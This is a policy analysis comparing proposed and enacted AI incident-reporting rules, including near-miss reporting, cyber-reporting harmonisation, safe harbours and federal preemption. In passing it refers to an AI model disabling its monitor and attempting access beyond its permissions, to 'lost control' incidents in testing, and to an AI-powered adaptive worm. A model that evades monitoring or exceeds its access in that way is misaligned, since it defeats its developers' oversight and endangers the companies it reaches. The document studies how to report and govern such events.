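| Proposal | Blocked attempt | Contracts copied | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring duty | No report | No report | None | None |
| OpenAI's written notice | No notice | Notice required | The supplier | "Prompt" |
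| OpenAI's own framework | Company decides | Company decides | The public | None in law |
| GovAI's near-miss reports | Probably required | Probably required | State offices and the AI Office | In New York and Illinois, noon on 10 June; in California, 22 June |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary report | Voluntary report | NIST, NSA and CISA | None binding |
| California's recommendations | Probably required | Probably required | Cal OES | 22 June |

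None of these proposals would do much if an ordinary company had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers. The company isn't a frontier developer, and the developer that trained the model might never hear what happened. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, with rules that depend on a system's autonomy, tools and setting rather than on the computing power used to train it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Their proposal would be a much larger change than the others because it could cover thousands of companies.

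### The 2023 attempt to align cyberattack reports

The US Department of Homeland Security has already tried to align the many federal rules for reporting cyber incidents. Its September 2023 report to Congress covered 52 requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Federal News Network counted 45 already in force. The requirements differed in much the same ways as the AI rules do. TechTarget lists differences in definitions, deadlines, report contents and ways of filing as the main obstacles to aligning them.

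The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident and a common form that companies could use under different rules. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) adds that companies would have to report most incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable one had occurred. An event would count even if the company were still investigating it. A data breach would not count if the data were adequately encrypted.

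Even if cyber reporting rules were perfectly aligned with one another, they would handle the example badly, because they generally require the victim to report. The supplier would have little reason to report some failed logins. The developer might have to report the disabled monitor as a compromise of its own systems, but only if a federal rule covered the company and treated the developer's own model as an intruder.

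Little seems to have come of the recommendations. Skadden notes that carrying them out fully required action by Congress. CISA included a section on harmonisation in its 2024 proposed rule, then missed the deadline for finishing the rule. In 2025, financial trade groups were still complaining that public and confidential reporting duties conflicted. The AI laws of New York and Illinois do match the department's timeline, combining a 72-hour deadline with a reasonable-belief trigger, but legislators could have taken both from the 2022 cyber statute.

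Aligning the states' AI rules should be much easier than aligning the 52 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents. There are only three state laws, and they already share a definition, which is the part Homeland Security found hard. The state offices could probably agree on a common form without new legislation. That would save developers some paperwork, but it wouldn't expand the kinds of events they have to report.

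### Who can change the definitions

California cannot require reports of more kinds of incidents unless its Legislature acts. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but not of which incidents developers must report.

OpenAI made its request in the final days of the 2026 session. On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four Californian bills that the Legislature had already passed, but they dealt with other subjects. Two concerned independent assessors and auditors, one protected children who use chatbots, and one covered gene synthesis. The governor's November announcement named no bill to expand incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

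Before then, Cal OES could explain how it interprets "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it decides how to sort the reports it receives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and say the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined Cal OES.

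New York may be able to expand its reporting rules without its legislature, because its new office can make rules and consider requiring more information after an incident. It is less certain that the office could add a new kind of incident, because the definition is in the statute and a developer would argue that only the legislature can widen it. In the EU, changing the definition of a serious incident would require amending the AI Act, but a revised Code of Practice could commit its signatories to reporting near misses.

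If only California widened its definition, the three states would no longer have the same one. A developer might then report an event to Cal OES without being required to report it to New York. A wider definition would also make it harder for a weak federal standard to replace California's rule, because the standard would have to be "substantially equivalent" to a broader rule.

### Would officials receive too many reports?

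A rule that covers near misses could make alarming reports hard to find among trivial ones. Models often fail at tasks, and a developer worried about fines might report every blocked web request.

Experience with the electricity grid suggests the opposite problem, too few reports, since adding attempted attacks to its standard produced only about three a year. AI developers would probably have more to report. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing. If 10 developers each reported 80 events a year, Cal OES would receive about 15 a week, which a small team could read. The number would be far higher if every failed attempt counted, so a near-miss rule needs a threshold like the one in the federal guidance. A state could also let developers summarise repeated minor failures and require a separate report only for a new kind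 of failure.

Reports are of limited use if officials can't compare them. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable without standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer has to keep. GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and a list of the data that developers must preserve. These measures matter more for near misses than for accidents, because a near miss may have no victim with records of its own.

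### Details that could help attackers or plaintiffs

A good report on a near miss explains how a model got past a safeguard, which an attacker would also like to know. GovAI's plan to share lessons across the industry would give more people this information. The risk is manageable because state reports are confidential, the first report needs only a plain description, and officials could withhold technical details from other companies until the developer has fixed the weakness.

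The fear that lawyers will use a report against the developer is a harder problem, and it grows as rules require more detail. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what engineers knew at the time. Matias and Zhang believe New York's act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want to make reporting less burdensome.

GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour to protect developers that report early and candidly. A safe harbour that is too broad would let a reckless company escape liability by filing a report. A narrower one could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The narrower version seems better, although it would reassure developers less.

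### Costs for smaller rivals

Some people suspect that OpenAI's proposals would also protect its lead. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that monitoring rules could create a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually applied to smaller ones. OpenAI says that stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

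Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. The objection is also weaker for reporting than for monitoring, because a short report takes little work, while monitoring every training run takes staff and computing power. A rule limited to frontier developers would exempt most start-ups, and Lehane wants federal requirements to apply only to a few well-resourced labs.

### Alignment on the weakest rule

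Governments that agree on one rule may settle on the version the fewest companies oppose. OpenAI wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied the states' present definition and barred states from going further, the injury requirement would become national law just as California was considering whether to drop it.

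The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed using California's law this way a year before the recommendations came out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

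Lehane replies that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but that depends on how Congress writes the law. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor, which would set a national minimum and let any state require more. Developers would still have to track some differences between states. But a federal floor could include a common form and a 72-hour deadline, which would remove much of the duplicated work without limiting what states can require developers to report.
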